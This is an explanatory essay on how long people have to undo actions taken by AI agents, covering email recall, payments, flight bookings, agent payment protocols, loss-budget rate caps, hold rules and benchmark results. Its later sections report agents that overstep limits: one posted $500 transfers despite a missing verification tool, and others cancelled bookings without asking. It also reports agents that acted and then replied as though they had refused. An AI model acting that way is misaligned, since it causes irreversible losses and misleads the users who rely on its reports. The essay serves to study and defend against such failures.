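After a user presses "Send", Gmail waits before delivering the message, and its "Undo" button cancels the delivery rather than recalling a delivered email. The wait is five seconds by default, and users can extend it to 10, 20 or 30 seconds (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). If the user presses the button in time, nobody else receives the email. After that, there is no other way to recall it, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*.

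Gmail's Undo Send button is available only in its app and on its website. An agent that sends email through Gmail's API doesn't get the delay that makes undoing possible, so its operator would have to hold the message in a queue, as Atomix does.

According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, the company's recall service looks for the message in recipients' mailboxes and deletes it, by default even if they have read it. The service keeps trying for up to 24 hours. Senders can recall messages up to 365 days old by default, and administrators can set this limit anywhere from five minutes to ten years, according to Neowin's *Microsoft announces new updates for Message Recall feature in Exchange Online*.

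The window is long, but recall was originally limited to mailboxes within the sender's own organisation, for what Microsoft called privacy and legal reasons. Recall doesn't remove copies that a recipient has forwarded manually. If a mailbox is under a legal hold, the recalled message can still turn up in a search for evidence.

Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (July 2026) announced that message recall would extend to emails sent to other organisations, with a rollout planned for August and September. The receiving side decides whether to allow a recall, as it does with a FedNow return request. The feature is off by default, and the recipient's organisation has to switch it on and add the sender's organisation to a list. A rental firm could therefore ask its regular suppliers to allow recalls, but it couldn't recall an email to a customer's Gmail address.

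In a reply to users, Microsoft reported that 98 percent of the millions of messages people try to recall each day are successfully recalled. This rate measures deletion, and recipients may already have read or acted on a message before it was deleted. Microsoft added that recipients outside the sender's organization caused less than 0.02 percent of the failures, probably because people rarely attempt a recall they know won't work. The success rate therefore doesn't show how often recall would work for an agent that writes mostly to customers.

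Deleting a chat message, like deleting a wrong price from a public page, can't take back what people have already read or seen in a notification. TinyFish cites a similar warning from the US Federal Trade Commission that deleting a post doesn't affect copies other people have saved.

### Flight bookings

Airline bookings in the United States have a longer window even though the sums are much larger. If a traveller books at least a week before departure, federal rules require the airline to choose between allowing free cancellation for 24 hours and holding the fare for 24 hours without payment. The rule applies whatever the ticket price, but TinyFish points out that it covers only bookings made directly with the airline.

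A shopping agent that compares prices might find the same seat for $10 less at an online travel agency and buy it there. The traveller may then lose the 24 hours they would have had to correct a wrong date. An agent told only to find the lowest price has no reason to consider that loss.

A free cancellation can also cost the traveller money. If the agent booked the wrong date and the price for the right date rose overnight, the traveller gets a full refund but pays more for the new booking.

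The table brings these windows together. It leaves out special cases, such as fraud, that can have longer deadlines.

| Action | Window | Who can undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online card payment, before capture | Usually 5 to 7 days | The merchant | The customer couldn't use the money during the hold |
| Card payment, after capture | Set by the merchant for refunds; usually 120 days for disputes | The merchant, or the customer's bank if there is a valid reason | Fees, and a contest over evidence |
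| US batch transfer (ACH) | Five banking days, for certain errors | The sender, through its bank | The whole sum, if the account is empty |
| Wire | None once final | The recipient's side, if it agrees | The whole sum |
| FedNow | None once final; 60 days to ask | The recipient's bank, if it agrees | The whole sum |
| SEPA Instant | None after about ten seconds | The recipient's side, if it agrees | The whole sum |
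| Blockchain transfer | None once final | The recipient | The whole sum and the network fee |
| Email sent in Gmail's app | 5 to 30 seconds | The sender | Nothing |
| Outlook email within one organisation | 365 days by default | The sender | What people read or forwarded |
| Chat message | Set by the app | The sender, and sometimes an administrator | What people read or copied |
| US flight booked directly, a week or more ahead | 24 hours | The traveller | A higher price for the replacement |

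### Payment protocols for agents

Since 2025, payment and technology companies have been writing rules for purchases by agents. The rules mostly establish what the customer allowed the agent to buy and do little to extend the time for reversing a purchase.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

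If the customer is present, they see the final basket and approve it. If they aren't, the purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The customer approves a set of constraints, say a van for next weekend at no more than $500. They do so on a screen that doesn't involve a language model, so the agent can't misrepresent what they are signing.
2. The agent finds a van, and the rental firm sends it a signed checkout with the exact terms.
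3. The agent signs mandates for that particular checkout and presents them with the customer's original approval.
4. The rental firm and the companies handling the payment check the purchase against the constraints. Ordinary code has to do this checking.
5. If the checks pass, the payment goes through, and the parties receive signed receipts.

AP2 also limits how much an agent can do with one approval. The specification recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows. An agent may not present an approval again unless the previous attempt was rejected. This is meant to stop it from buying several vans with permission for one. In the stopping-distance formula, these rules reduce the number of wrong purchases an agent can make before someone notices. The expiry date only ends the permission and doesn't give anyone more time to cancel a purchase.

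The AP2 specification has no procedure for cancellations or refunds. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts serve as evidence of what each party saw and approved, but others decide the outcome. Because AP2 works with any payment method, the same mandate could lead to a card payment that the customer can dispute for months or to an instant transfer that is final in seconds.

Good evidence can weaken the customer's case. Suppose the agent books a van in Portland, Maine, for someone in Portland, Oregon. If the constraints mentioned only the date and the price, the booking passes every check, and the mandates show that the agent stayed within its permission. The rental firm then has a stronger defence than it would have had without the mandates.

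Visa Intelligent Commerce issues card credentials that only a particular agent can use and ties the agent's payments to the customer's instructions. Customers can set spending limits, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were making live purchases from independent merchants in Europe.

Visa also added agents to its general rules in April 2026. TinyFish reports that purchases must follow the cardholder's criteria, cancellation limits must be disclosed, and order confirmations must be kept for at least 120 days. Disclosure could help a customer use an existing cancellation window but doesn't create one. The 120 days match the usual time limit for disputes, but a merchant that keeps records only that long might no longer have them when one of the 540-day travel disputes arrives.

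FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules as of April 2026, so disputes over purchases by agents fall under rules written for other kinds of payment. However, Mastercard and Google have developed Verifiable Intent, a system that, according to AlgeriaTech, links a customer's identity, their instructions and the resulting transaction in a record that is hard to alter. Like AP2's mandates, this record can help show who was at fault.

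None of these schemes deals well with a purchase that the agent was allowed to make but the customer didn't want. FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. Under Regulation E, the payment may not count as unauthorised, because the customer gave the agent access to the account. According to TinyFish, Visa's public list of dispute reasons has no entry for a product that arrived as described but was a poor choice. The customer's best hope is probably the shop's ordinary returns policy, which doesn't depend on who made the mistake.

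Visa's *Designing for autonomous payments* (2026) lists revocability and the allocation of liability among the things that still need to be in place before purchases by agents can grow safely. Revoking an agent's permission would prevent further purchases but would not reverse those already made.

*ADRP* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body in April, would lengthen the window by adding a dispute process to AP2. An agent that noticed something wrong could raise a flag, which would lapse unless the customer confirmed it within a set period. The customer could then pay a fee and file a binding dispute. If a third party was holding the money in escrow, an arbitrator could release it to the seller, return it to the customer or split it between them. Having to wait longer for their money would give sellers a reason to refuse such payments or charge more for them.

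## Keeping a reversibility margin before committing

A 24-hour cancellation window is no help to a traveller who discovers a wrong date after 25 hours. Someone has to notice the error, decide what to do and finish the undo before the window closes. The time left over is the reversibility margin:

M = W − (t_detect + t_decide + t_undo)

W is the undo window, t_detect and t_decide mean the same as in the stopping-time formula, and t_undo is the time the undo takes. If the margin is negative, the window closes before the undo is finished.

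Suppose the rental firm's agent sends email through Gmail's website, with the undo delay at its maximum of 30 seconds, and a clerk reviews each message ten minutes later. The margin is 30 − 600 = −570 seconds, even without counting the time the clerk takes to decide. Deciding faster wouldn't help, because the wait before the review is 20 times as long as the undo window.

The agent also books flights, which the firm can cancel within 24 hours of booking. A clerk checks the bookings every 12 hours and needs an hour to cancel one. In the worst case, the agent books the wrong date just after a check, and the margin is 24 − 12 − 1 = 11 hours. This schedule gives the clerk only one chance to catch the error in time. If the clerk misses it at the first check, the next check comes at hour 24 and the margin is −1 hour.

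Even a long window can expire over a weekend. If an agent deletes a Railway volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the 48-hour delay has run out.

### Worst-case and average times

Whether to use worst-case or average times in the formula depends on how much harm a missed window would do. Suppose a firm's staff notice 99 percent of errors within an hour, but take 60 hours to notice the rest because of weekends. The average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 60 = 1.59 hours. With a 24-hour window and an undo that takes an hour, the average margin is more than 21 hours, but one error in a hundred still misses the window.

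If the firm misses about 10 of its 1,000 errors a year and each costs $20, it loses about $200 a year. That is less than the cost of hiring someone to work weekends, so the average is a good enough guide. But if a single missed error could cost $500,000 and close the firm, catching the other 99 in time doesn't make up for it, and the firm has to plan for the 60 hours.

Small losses are safe to average only if they are largely independent. Fintechpov points out that businesses can budget for fraud because it consists of many separate events, whereas an agent that has looked up one wrong address may use it for every later payment. A thousand independent $20 errors are a nuisance when spread over a year, but if an agent makes them all in one night, the business loses $20,000 before anyone arrives at work.

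The worst case may have no limit, because it's possible that nobody ever looks. An operator can deal with this by making release depend on approval instead of a timer. A 15-minute timer sends a queued email whether or not anyone has read it. If approval is required, the email waits until a reviewer approves it, so the work stops if the reviewer forgets about the queue.

### Ways to restore a negative margin

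The most direct remedy is to delay the release, which lengthens W. If the firm holds the agent's emails in a queue for 15 minutes, and the clerk reviews them after 10 minutes and takes 1 more to decide and delete a bad one, the margin becomes 15 − 10 − 1 = 4 minutes. The queue also delays every correct email by 15 minutes.

A delay can also confuse whoever requested the action. After Railway introduced its 48-hour delay, the user meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions weren't working. The volumes were still listed and the success message didn't mention the delay, so meirelon kept repeating deletions that were already queued. An agent could easily repeat its requests for the same reason.

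The operator also has to recheck a held action when releasing it, because the permission for it may have changed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) reports a test in which an agent's permission was withdrawn after it was checked but before the write took effect, and 9.1 percent of writes were unsafe. Similarly, a customer may cancel an order while its refund is queued.

Faster detection shortens t_detect without delaying correct actions. In the Gmail example, a program would have to read each message and raise an alarm within seconds. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends such monitoring especially where the stakes are high or actions are irreversible. It warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm people with alarms or miss serious failures.

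Another approach, which Fintechpov calls progressive commitment, is to do a small part first and wait for the result. Before paying a supplier $20,000, an agent sends $1 and asks the supplier to confirm through a separate channel that the money is usable. If the confirmation arrives, the agent sends more; otherwise it stops. The margin on the $1 may still be negative, but the possible loss is now $1. The test adds a fee and a delay. It must also resemble the real payment, because a misleading success is worse than no test, and a $1 transfer can succeed where a large one would fail.

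Putting the irreversible step last gives the operator more time to find mistakes in the earlier ones. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system in which several agents work on the same data in a set order. Like Atomix, the system delays an agent's outgoing mail and payments until earlier work has committed, so agents that could have worked in parallel sometimes have to wait for each other.

For data, the best remedy is often a backup that is stored outside the system the agent is working on and that no credential within the agent's reach can erase. PocketOS's backups didn't meet this standard because they were on the deleted volume. The firm loses whatever changed since the last backup, which can be almost a day's data if backups are nightly. Each extra copy costs money to store, and any customer data in it has to be protected. The copy also has to last until someone discovers the mistake. CoAgent's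 tools save what they need for an undo before they run, but the system erases that copy when the agent commits, so it doesn't help with a mistake discovered the next day.

The operator can also cap how fast the agent acts. This limits how many irreversible mistakes the agent can make before someone stops it, though it doesn't change the margin of any single action.

### Rate caps from a loss budget

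Suppose the firm can accept a loss of at most B from one incident. If the agent can lose money at rate r and the stopping time is T, the loss is at most r × T, so the firm needs:

r × T ≤ B, and therefore r ≤ B / T

With a budget of $1,000 and a stopping time of 120 seconds, the cap is 1,000 / 120, or about $8.33 a second. If every payment is $100, the agent may make one every 12 seconds. The price of an action has to include everything it triggers, such as the billing email that follows a rate change.

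The stopping time has to be a worst-case figure. If the staff take 20 minutes instead of two, the same cap allows a loss of $10,000.

How the software measures the rate also matters. A cap of $500 per calendar minute averages $8.33 a second, but a two-minute incident from 12:00:59 to 12:02:59 touches three calendar minutes. The agent could spend $500 in each, so the firm could lose $1,500. A limit of $1,000 in any 120 seconds prevents this.

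A limit on the total between reviews doesn't require an estimate of the stopping time. If the agent may spend $1,000 and then has to wait for a person, the firm can't lose more than $1,000, even if nobody checks for a week. *RATION* (2026) describes such a monitor, which keeps running totals and checks each proposed call against them. The monitor blocks any call that would break an explicit limit. If a call would cross a softer threshold, which marks unusual behavior, the monitor holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and then raises the threshold by half to avoid constant interruptions. After five interruptions, a $1,000 threshold would rise to about $7,600, so a loss budget has to be one of the explicit limits.

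*Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes pricing each action against a reserve of money that shrinks as the agent works. Ordinary code compares the proposed action with a safe default and either runs it or replaces it with something less risky. The prices reflect unusually large losses as well as typical ones. Both this method and RATION depend on someone setting sensible prices or limits, which is much easier for payments than for deleted files.

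The response to reaching a cap can escalate in stages. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests circuit breakers that first slow down unusually fast agents or raise their transaction costs, and pause all non-essential activity only in the most serious cases.

Caps fail when one call can cause the whole loss. The PocketOS agent sent one deletion request, so even a limit of one request an hour would have allowed it. A cap in dollars wouldn't have helped either, because the request had no price. With payments, the result depends on whether the software counts the money before or after the payment goes through. Suppose an agent under the $8.33 cap makes a single payment of $50,000. If the software allows the payment and then makes the agent wait until its average is back under the cap, the agent sits idle for 100 minutes after the $50,000 is gone.

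The firm therefore needs a ceiling on each action as well. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends that agents issuing refunds or changing credit limits send anything above a fixed amount to a person. It recommends a lower ceiling for agents that act alone and whose actions are hard to reverse. The paper adds that a ceiling alone is not enough, because an agent could make many payments just below it. Under a $1,000 ceiling with no other limit, 50 payments of $999 cost nearly as much as the single $50,000 payment.

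### When to hold an action

Holding every action would make an agent safe but slow. An operator should hold an action when the expected loss avoided is greater than the cost of waiting:

p × c × L > K

Here p is the probability that the action is wrong, c is the chance of catching the error during the hold, L is the loss that catching it would avoid, and K is the cost of the delay. Suppose 1 percent of an agent's supplier payments are wrong, a reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors during the hold, an uncaught error costs $5,000 and the delay costs $5. Then:

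0.01 × 0.60 × $5,000 = $30

For every 1,000 payments it holds, the firm would pay $5,000 for the delays ($5 per payment) and avoid $30,000 in losses, so it should hold them. The four errors that the reviewer missed would still cost $20,000.

The result is fairly robust in this example. Holding remains worthwhile until the error rate falls below about 0.17 percent, the chance of catching an error falls below 10 percent, or the loss falls below about $833. If nobody reviews the queue, however, c is zero and the firm pays $5 for each hold without any benefit.

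L should include only what the firm couldn't recover by undoing the action later. If the firm could reverse a wrong payment for $100, holding would avoid an expected loss of only 0.01 × 0.60 × $100 = $0.60. Paying immediately and correcting the occasional mistake would be cheaper.

The firm can use the same calculation to decide how long to hold the payment. Suppose a second hour would raise the chance of catching an error from 60 to 65 percent and cost another $5. The extra five points are worth 0.01 × 0.05 × $5,000 = $2.50, which is less than the added cost, so the firm should release the payment after the first hour.

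A hold can also last until the agent has settled a particular fact. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that blocks a refund until the agent confirms or abandons its provisional conclusion that the customer is eligible. Reversible actions go through without this check.

Waiting is most useful when the options are hard to tell apart at first and delay does little harm, according to the mathematical model in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026). The paper mentions aircraft collision avoidance, where it can be best to delay the advice to climb or descend until the right choice is clearer.

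The formula uses averages, so it doesn't suit a loss that the firm couldn't survive. A payment with a one-in-a-million chance of bankrupting a firm worth $10 million has an expected loss of only $10, but the owners may reasonably pay much more than that to have the payment checked first.

### Quasi-option value

In the 1970s, economists studied the similar problem of whether to build on wild land whose value was still uncertain. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) developed the idea of quasi-option value, the value of the information a decision-maker can gain and use by delaying an irreversible decision.

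Suppose the rental firm's agent proposes to delete some old booking records. Deleting them would save $100 in storage this month and another $100 next month. But the firm has a 15 percent chance of needing the records for a lawsuit, which would make them worth $1,000. Otherwise they are worthless. The firm will find out next month whether it needs them.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
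| Delete now | $100 + $100 | $200 |
| Keep the records whatever happens | 0.15 × $1,000 | $150 |
| Wait a month, then decide | 0.15 × $1,000 + 0.85 × $100 | $235 |

If the firm considers only the first two choices, it will delete the records. Waiting is better because the firm can keep the records if there is a lawsuit and delete them if there isn't.

Under Arrow and Fisher's definition, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value*, the quasi-option value here is $235 − $150 = $85, the amount that the prospect of news adds to the value of keeping the records this month. Counting it turns a $50 advantage for deletion into a $35 advantage for waiting. In *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, the OECD prefers to use the term for the overall gain from waiting, which is $35 here.

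Waiting has this value only if it brings information. If the firm will know no more next month than it does now, keeping the records is worth $150 and deleting them is worth $200, so it should delete them now. Likewise, holding an agent's actions has no such value unless the operator arranges for someone to learn something in the meantime.

An irreversible action can be right even when more information is coming. If storage cost $200 a month, deleting the records now would save $400, while waiting would be worth 0.15 × $1,000 + 0.85 × $200 = $320. The firm should then delete them immediately and accept the risk.

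Economists agree that the prospect of more information strengthens the case for waiting when a choice is all-or-nothing, such as whether to delete a set of records. They have disagreed about whether the same is true for choices of degree, such as how much to invest. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that it usually is, and that the exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

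Sometimes a decision-maker can get the information only by acting. In Fisher and Hanemann's example, an offshore oil company may not know whether a site contains enough oil until it drills exploratory wells. This strengthens the case for acting, but perhaps only on a small scale. Fintechpov's test payment works the same way, because waiting another week wouldn't show whether the supplier can use money sent to that address.

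Quasi-option value may matter less than getting the basic estimates right. The OECD chapter cites a study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty about their value justified more conservation, but that valuing them properly had a considerably larger effect. An operator should probably work out what a lost database would cost before refining its estimate of the value of waiting another hour.

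### Acting first or checking first

Designers of agent systems have taken two positions on when people should check an agent's work. One is to let the agent act, then undo whatever turns out to be wrong. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early and influential argument for this in *GoEX*. At the time, people usually checked a model's code or command before running it, but Patil and colleagues argued that code is hard to understand and its result is often easier to judge.

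GoEX ran a model's actions and offered the user a way to undo them. For a request to a web service, it looked up the matching undo action in a table. If there was none, it asked the model to write one and later recorded whether it worked. For databases and files, GoEX could first test the action and its undo in an isolated copy, or use database transactions or Git to guarantee a rollback.

Patil and colleagues acknowledged that an email can't be unsent once a short time has passed. For such actions they relied on "damage confinement", limiting the agent's permissions, for example by letting it read email but not send it. They also thought that checking before the agent acts might be better for some work. In their examples, tasting a cake is a better test than reading the recipe, but for an audit report it may be better to check the process.

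The weakest part of the design was the undo written by the model. Patil and colleagues accepted that the model could be wrong once about each new kind of action, since GoEX would record the failure. That is reasonable for a calendar entry, but a single failure could lose a database. Developers who needed guarantees could restrict GoEX to actions whose undo they had approved. GoEX also treated deleting a Slack message as an undo, although someone may already have read it.

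The opposite position is to hold effects and check them first. miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, proposes placing a layer of software between an agent and every service it uses. Despite the essay's title, the layer works mainly by holding actions back:

- Reading and other harmless actions go through immediately.
- Internal messages, calendar entries and edits wait in a queue as drafts, and a person reviews them in batches.
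- Purchases, permanent deletions and messages to outsiders wait for explicit approval.

In the essay's example, a recruiting agent works for an hour and leaves 17 drafts, calendar entries and record changes for review. miclchen estimates that reviewing them would take three to five minutes, although nobody has tested this. The essay also argues that checking first can make an agent more useful. Many people refuse to give an agent access to their email because one bad message could do serious harm, but they might grant access if every message waited for approval.

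miclchen is frank about the costs. Urgent replies may go out too late, agents may mistake queued emails for sent ones, and someone has to build a way to hold actions for each service. Reviewers may also approve a large batch without reading it properly.

*The Perils of Agency* (2026), based on interviews with 35 developers of agent products, reports that seven limited their agents' autonomy by having people confirm or revise actions. Some others designed actions so that users could undo them. The interviews also suggest that safety controls tend to narrow what an agent can do or require more human work.

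The two positions are closer than they first appear. GoEX's transaction option ran a database change but didn't commit it until the user approved, which is a form of checking first. Patil and colleagues also wanted services to offer dry runs, which show what an action would do without doing it. A good preview lets a person judge the result before it takes effect, so there is less reason to act first.

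For files, an agent can keep working while its changes wait. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a system that lets a coding agent start later steps in private copies before earlier ones have finished. The system commits the results in order and discards any that depended on a wrong guess. Agents finished 1.27 to 1.35 times faster, and in 4,010 audited records the system never accepted a result it should have rejected. It checks only whether a step used the right inputs, so it would still commit a bad edit based on correct information.

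*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) compared bold and cautious planning by language models in two text-based games where the agent couldn't see everything at once. Both reached similar accuracy. When the agents had reliable background knowledge, the bold ones needed far fewer calls to the model. Without it, they saved few calls and failed more often. The paper recommends committing early when that knowledge is reliable and failures are easy to recover from. The games were artificial, and failed moves in them had no real-world consequences.

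The reversibility margin is a practical way to choose between acting first and checking first. If the margin is positive even in the worst case and the undo is easy and tested, acting first saves time at little risk. If the margin is negative and the loss would be serious, the agent must check first. The hardest cases are in between, such as an order that the firm can cancel for a fee. For these, the delay rule is a better guide than a general preference for acting or checking first.

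### When waiting does the harm

Delay can itself be irreversible. Suppose the $5,000 payment in the earlier example would secure a supplier's special offer worth $400 to the firm, and the offer has a 20 percent chance of expiring during the hold. The cost of waiting is now $5 + 0.20 × $400 = $85. Holding the payment still avoids an expected loss of only $30, so the agent should pay immediately. Asking the supplier to extend the offer would be even better, because it would keep both options open.

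In *When to Commit and When to Defer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied decisions in which information improves while options expire. They proved that if the expected benefit of better information is at least as large as the loss from delay, an agent needs to decide now only about the options that are about to expire, and can leave the rest until it knows more. It can also decide to let an expiring option lapse.

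In one test, programs ordered stock from two suppliers. The cheaper supplier stopped taking orders before an updated sales forecast arrived, while the more expensive one accepted orders both before and after. Programs that left the expensive orders until after the forecast earned more than programs that could place them at any time. But when the researchers added a large enough surcharge for late orders, placing some of them early became the better choice. These programs learned by trial and error in a simulation and didn't use language models.

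An operator should also be careful about who sets the deadline. A fraudster can invent an expiring offer to get a payment released before its hold ends, so it would be unwise to shorten the delay solely because of an urgent message from outside.

During an attack, the harm continues while an agent waits for approval. Suppose an intruder is copying 1,000 customer records a minute, and an agent proposes to suspend the account the intruder is using. If the agent waits ten minutes for approval, the intruder gets another 10,000 records, which nobody can take back. If the agent suspends the account immediately and is wrong, an employee can't work for ten minutes. The agent should act before getting approval, but it should suspend the account rather than delete it, so that a person can easily reverse a mistake.

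The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy. Spending money on reducing emissions may be irreversible, which is a reason to wait for better science, but the warming that occurs in the meantime may also be irreversible. A calculation that counts only the irreversible effects of acting is biased toward doing nothing. The operator should therefore include what will be lost during the hold in the comparison. For emergencies, the operator should make the comparison in advance, because there may be no time during an attack.

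### When small steps add up

An agent can also cause irreversible harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. If it makes 50,000 payments of two cents for price data that turns out to be old, it spends $1,000 even though no single payment looks suspicious. Fintechpov suggests that the agent should check whether each purchase was useful before paying the same seller again.

Disclosures accumulate too. A customer's postcode, date of birth and rental dates may each seem harmless, but together they can identify the person. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) tested this kind of problem with a calendar agent running Qwen3-30B. Each disclosure was permissible alone, but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. A guard that tracked the total and blocked anything beyond the agreed limit prevented all such failures in 60 runs, and it didn't block any harmless runs. The limit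 has to be set in advance, which a firm may find hard to do for ordinary correspondence.

An average rate of harm per step can hide harm that occurs in every run. *G-CARB* (2026) shows why operators should judge a whole run. Suppose a firm allows harm in at most 1 percent of steps, and its agent always completes 99 harmless steps before leaking a customer's data in the hundredth. The agent stays within the limit even though it leaks data in every run.

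Accumulation can also use up the time needed to undo actions that are reversible individually. If one person has to undo n actions, and each takes time u, the margin becomes:

M = W − (t_detect + t_decide + n × u)

Suppose a clerk checks an agent's flight bookings every 12 hours, can cancel them for free within 24 hours of booking, and needs two minutes to cancel each one. If the agent makes 1,000 wrong bookings just after a check, the clerk will find them at the next check and have 12 hours, or 720 minutes, left to cancel them. Even starting immediately and working without a break, the clerk can cancel at most 360, so the free cancellation period will end for the other 640. The firm can avoid this by limiting the number of unchecked bookings, or by setting up a bulk cancellation program and testing it before the agent starts work.

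## How well agents and gates recognise irreversible actions

A limit on unchecked bookings or a hold on large payments protects a firm only if something recognises the risky action before it runs. The agent itself, an automatic gate, or a person approving each request could do this. In tests from 2026, all three missed dangerous actions, and people did worst.

### Teaching programs what they can undo

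Researchers worked on this problem before language-model agents existed, mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots in two skills together, doing a task and returning to the starting position. Before taking an action, the robot used what it had learned about returning to estimate how likely it was to get back afterwards. If the estimate was too low, the robot skipped the action and returned to the start.

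In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78 percent without increasing the number of steps the program needed to solve the task. On a puck-pushing task, the robot eventually earned the same reward as it did with ordinary training but needed half as many manual resets. The estimates were least reliable early in training, because the robot learned which positions it couldn't escape partly by getting stuck in them.

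Being able to return to the start is a crude test, since breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both fail it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured how much an action puts out of reach compared with doing nothing:

d = (1/n) × the sum, over all n possible states x, of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here s is the state after the action and s′ is the state if the agent had done nothing. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can still reach x and 0 if it can't. Suppose there are ten possible states, all reachable if the agent did nothing. An action that makes one of them unreachable gets a penalty of 0.1, and an action that makes six unreachable gets 0.6.

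Comparing with inaction also prevents some unwanted interference. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. A program that loses reward whenever the starting state becomes unreachable takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it can't be undone. If the penalty is instead measured against inaction, the program has no reason to interfere, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

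Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) estimated reversibility from the order of events, as *Learning to Undo* (2025) explains. Their method counts how often one state comes after another in recorded runs. A broken vase always comes after a whole one, which gives a score of 1 and suggests that breaking it is irreversible. An open door comes after a closed one about half the time, so opening it scores 0.5. The method needs no labels, but a reversible step that the recorded program never reversed would also score close to 1. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trained a classifier to detect irreversible states and used it to decide when a robot should call for a person.

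It is hard to show that this work has influenced the training of today's language-model agents. Its methods are difficult to apply to real systems. A simulated robot can get stuck thousands of times, but no firm would let an agent learn by deleting thousands of live databases, and nobody can list every possible state of a company's systems. Recent tests also show little sign that agents have learned the same caution in some other way.

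### Whether agents hold back

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and either refuse the other or ask a question. The two tasks are identical except for a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead with the second, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that decides at random whether to act can't score above 25 percent.

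| Model | Acted when it should (%) | Held back when it should (%) | Both correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.7 |

The two best models have nearly the same overall score but opposite weaknesses. Operators who want to avoid irreversible mistakes would prefer the Claude model, and those who mostly care about finished work would prefer the Gemini model.

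When the agents should have held back, they did so properly in 59.9 percent of runs. In another 17.8 percent, they did no harm but never told the user that they were refusing. In 19.7 percent, they went ahead. In the remaining 2.6 percent (115 runs), they took the action and then gave a reply that read as a refusal.

Liu and colleagues call this last group post-hoc abstention and consider it the most dangerous. Their examples suggest that it includes two kinds of case. In some, the agent discovers the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory instructions, agents running on seven of the models cancelled first and pointed out the contradiction afterwards. In others, the agent knows about the problem before it acts. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing and still posted transfers of $500. In both kinds of case, someone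 who read only the agent's final reply could think it had taken no action.

Lack of information explains only some of the failures. In tasks where the problem became visible only along the way, 74 percent of the failures involved an agent that had received the relevant tool result and went ahead anyway. The agents were no more careful when a task would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5 percent of those tasks, compared with 61.8 percent of tasks that only asked for a report.

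The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which their developers have since replaced. Newer models aren't necessarily better at holding back. Across the generations that Liu and colleagues compared, the Claude models improved by 13 points and the Gemini models by 22, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse at holding back as they got better at completing tasks.

### Telling the user afterwards

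An agent can recognise a problem only if its tools reveal it. In November 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested this with the same kind of mix-up as the two Ana Silvas. A user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations fit. The agent can't undo the cancellation, so it should ask which one the user means. The researchers varied what the search returned, using 16 such tasks and 80 runs per agent for each variation. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent went ahead without asking:

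| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| One of two, with a total of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both reservations | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The newest models are better. When the search gave a total of two reservations, they always looked up the second one and never cancelled. The earlier agents cancelled in more than half of runs, although most could report the total correctly when researchers asked for it separately.

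Some agents mentioned the second reservation only after the cancellation had gone through. When Qwen3.5-27B went ahead despite the total of two matches, its closing message mentioned the other match 63 percent of the time. That message would be useful if the user could still reverse the cancellation. But when the researchers made actions reversible for 13 of the earlier agents, several acted more often. Of the 12 that acted on one of two records, 11 told the user about the other in at most half of those runs.

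The agents did better when a record contradicted something the user had said. When the user asked them to delete a folder and said it was empty, but the search showed one item in it, the earlier agents that reliably did such tasks went ahead in 28 percent of runs. Without the user's remark, they went ahead in 67 percent. Operators could therefore encourage people to state their assumptions in a request.

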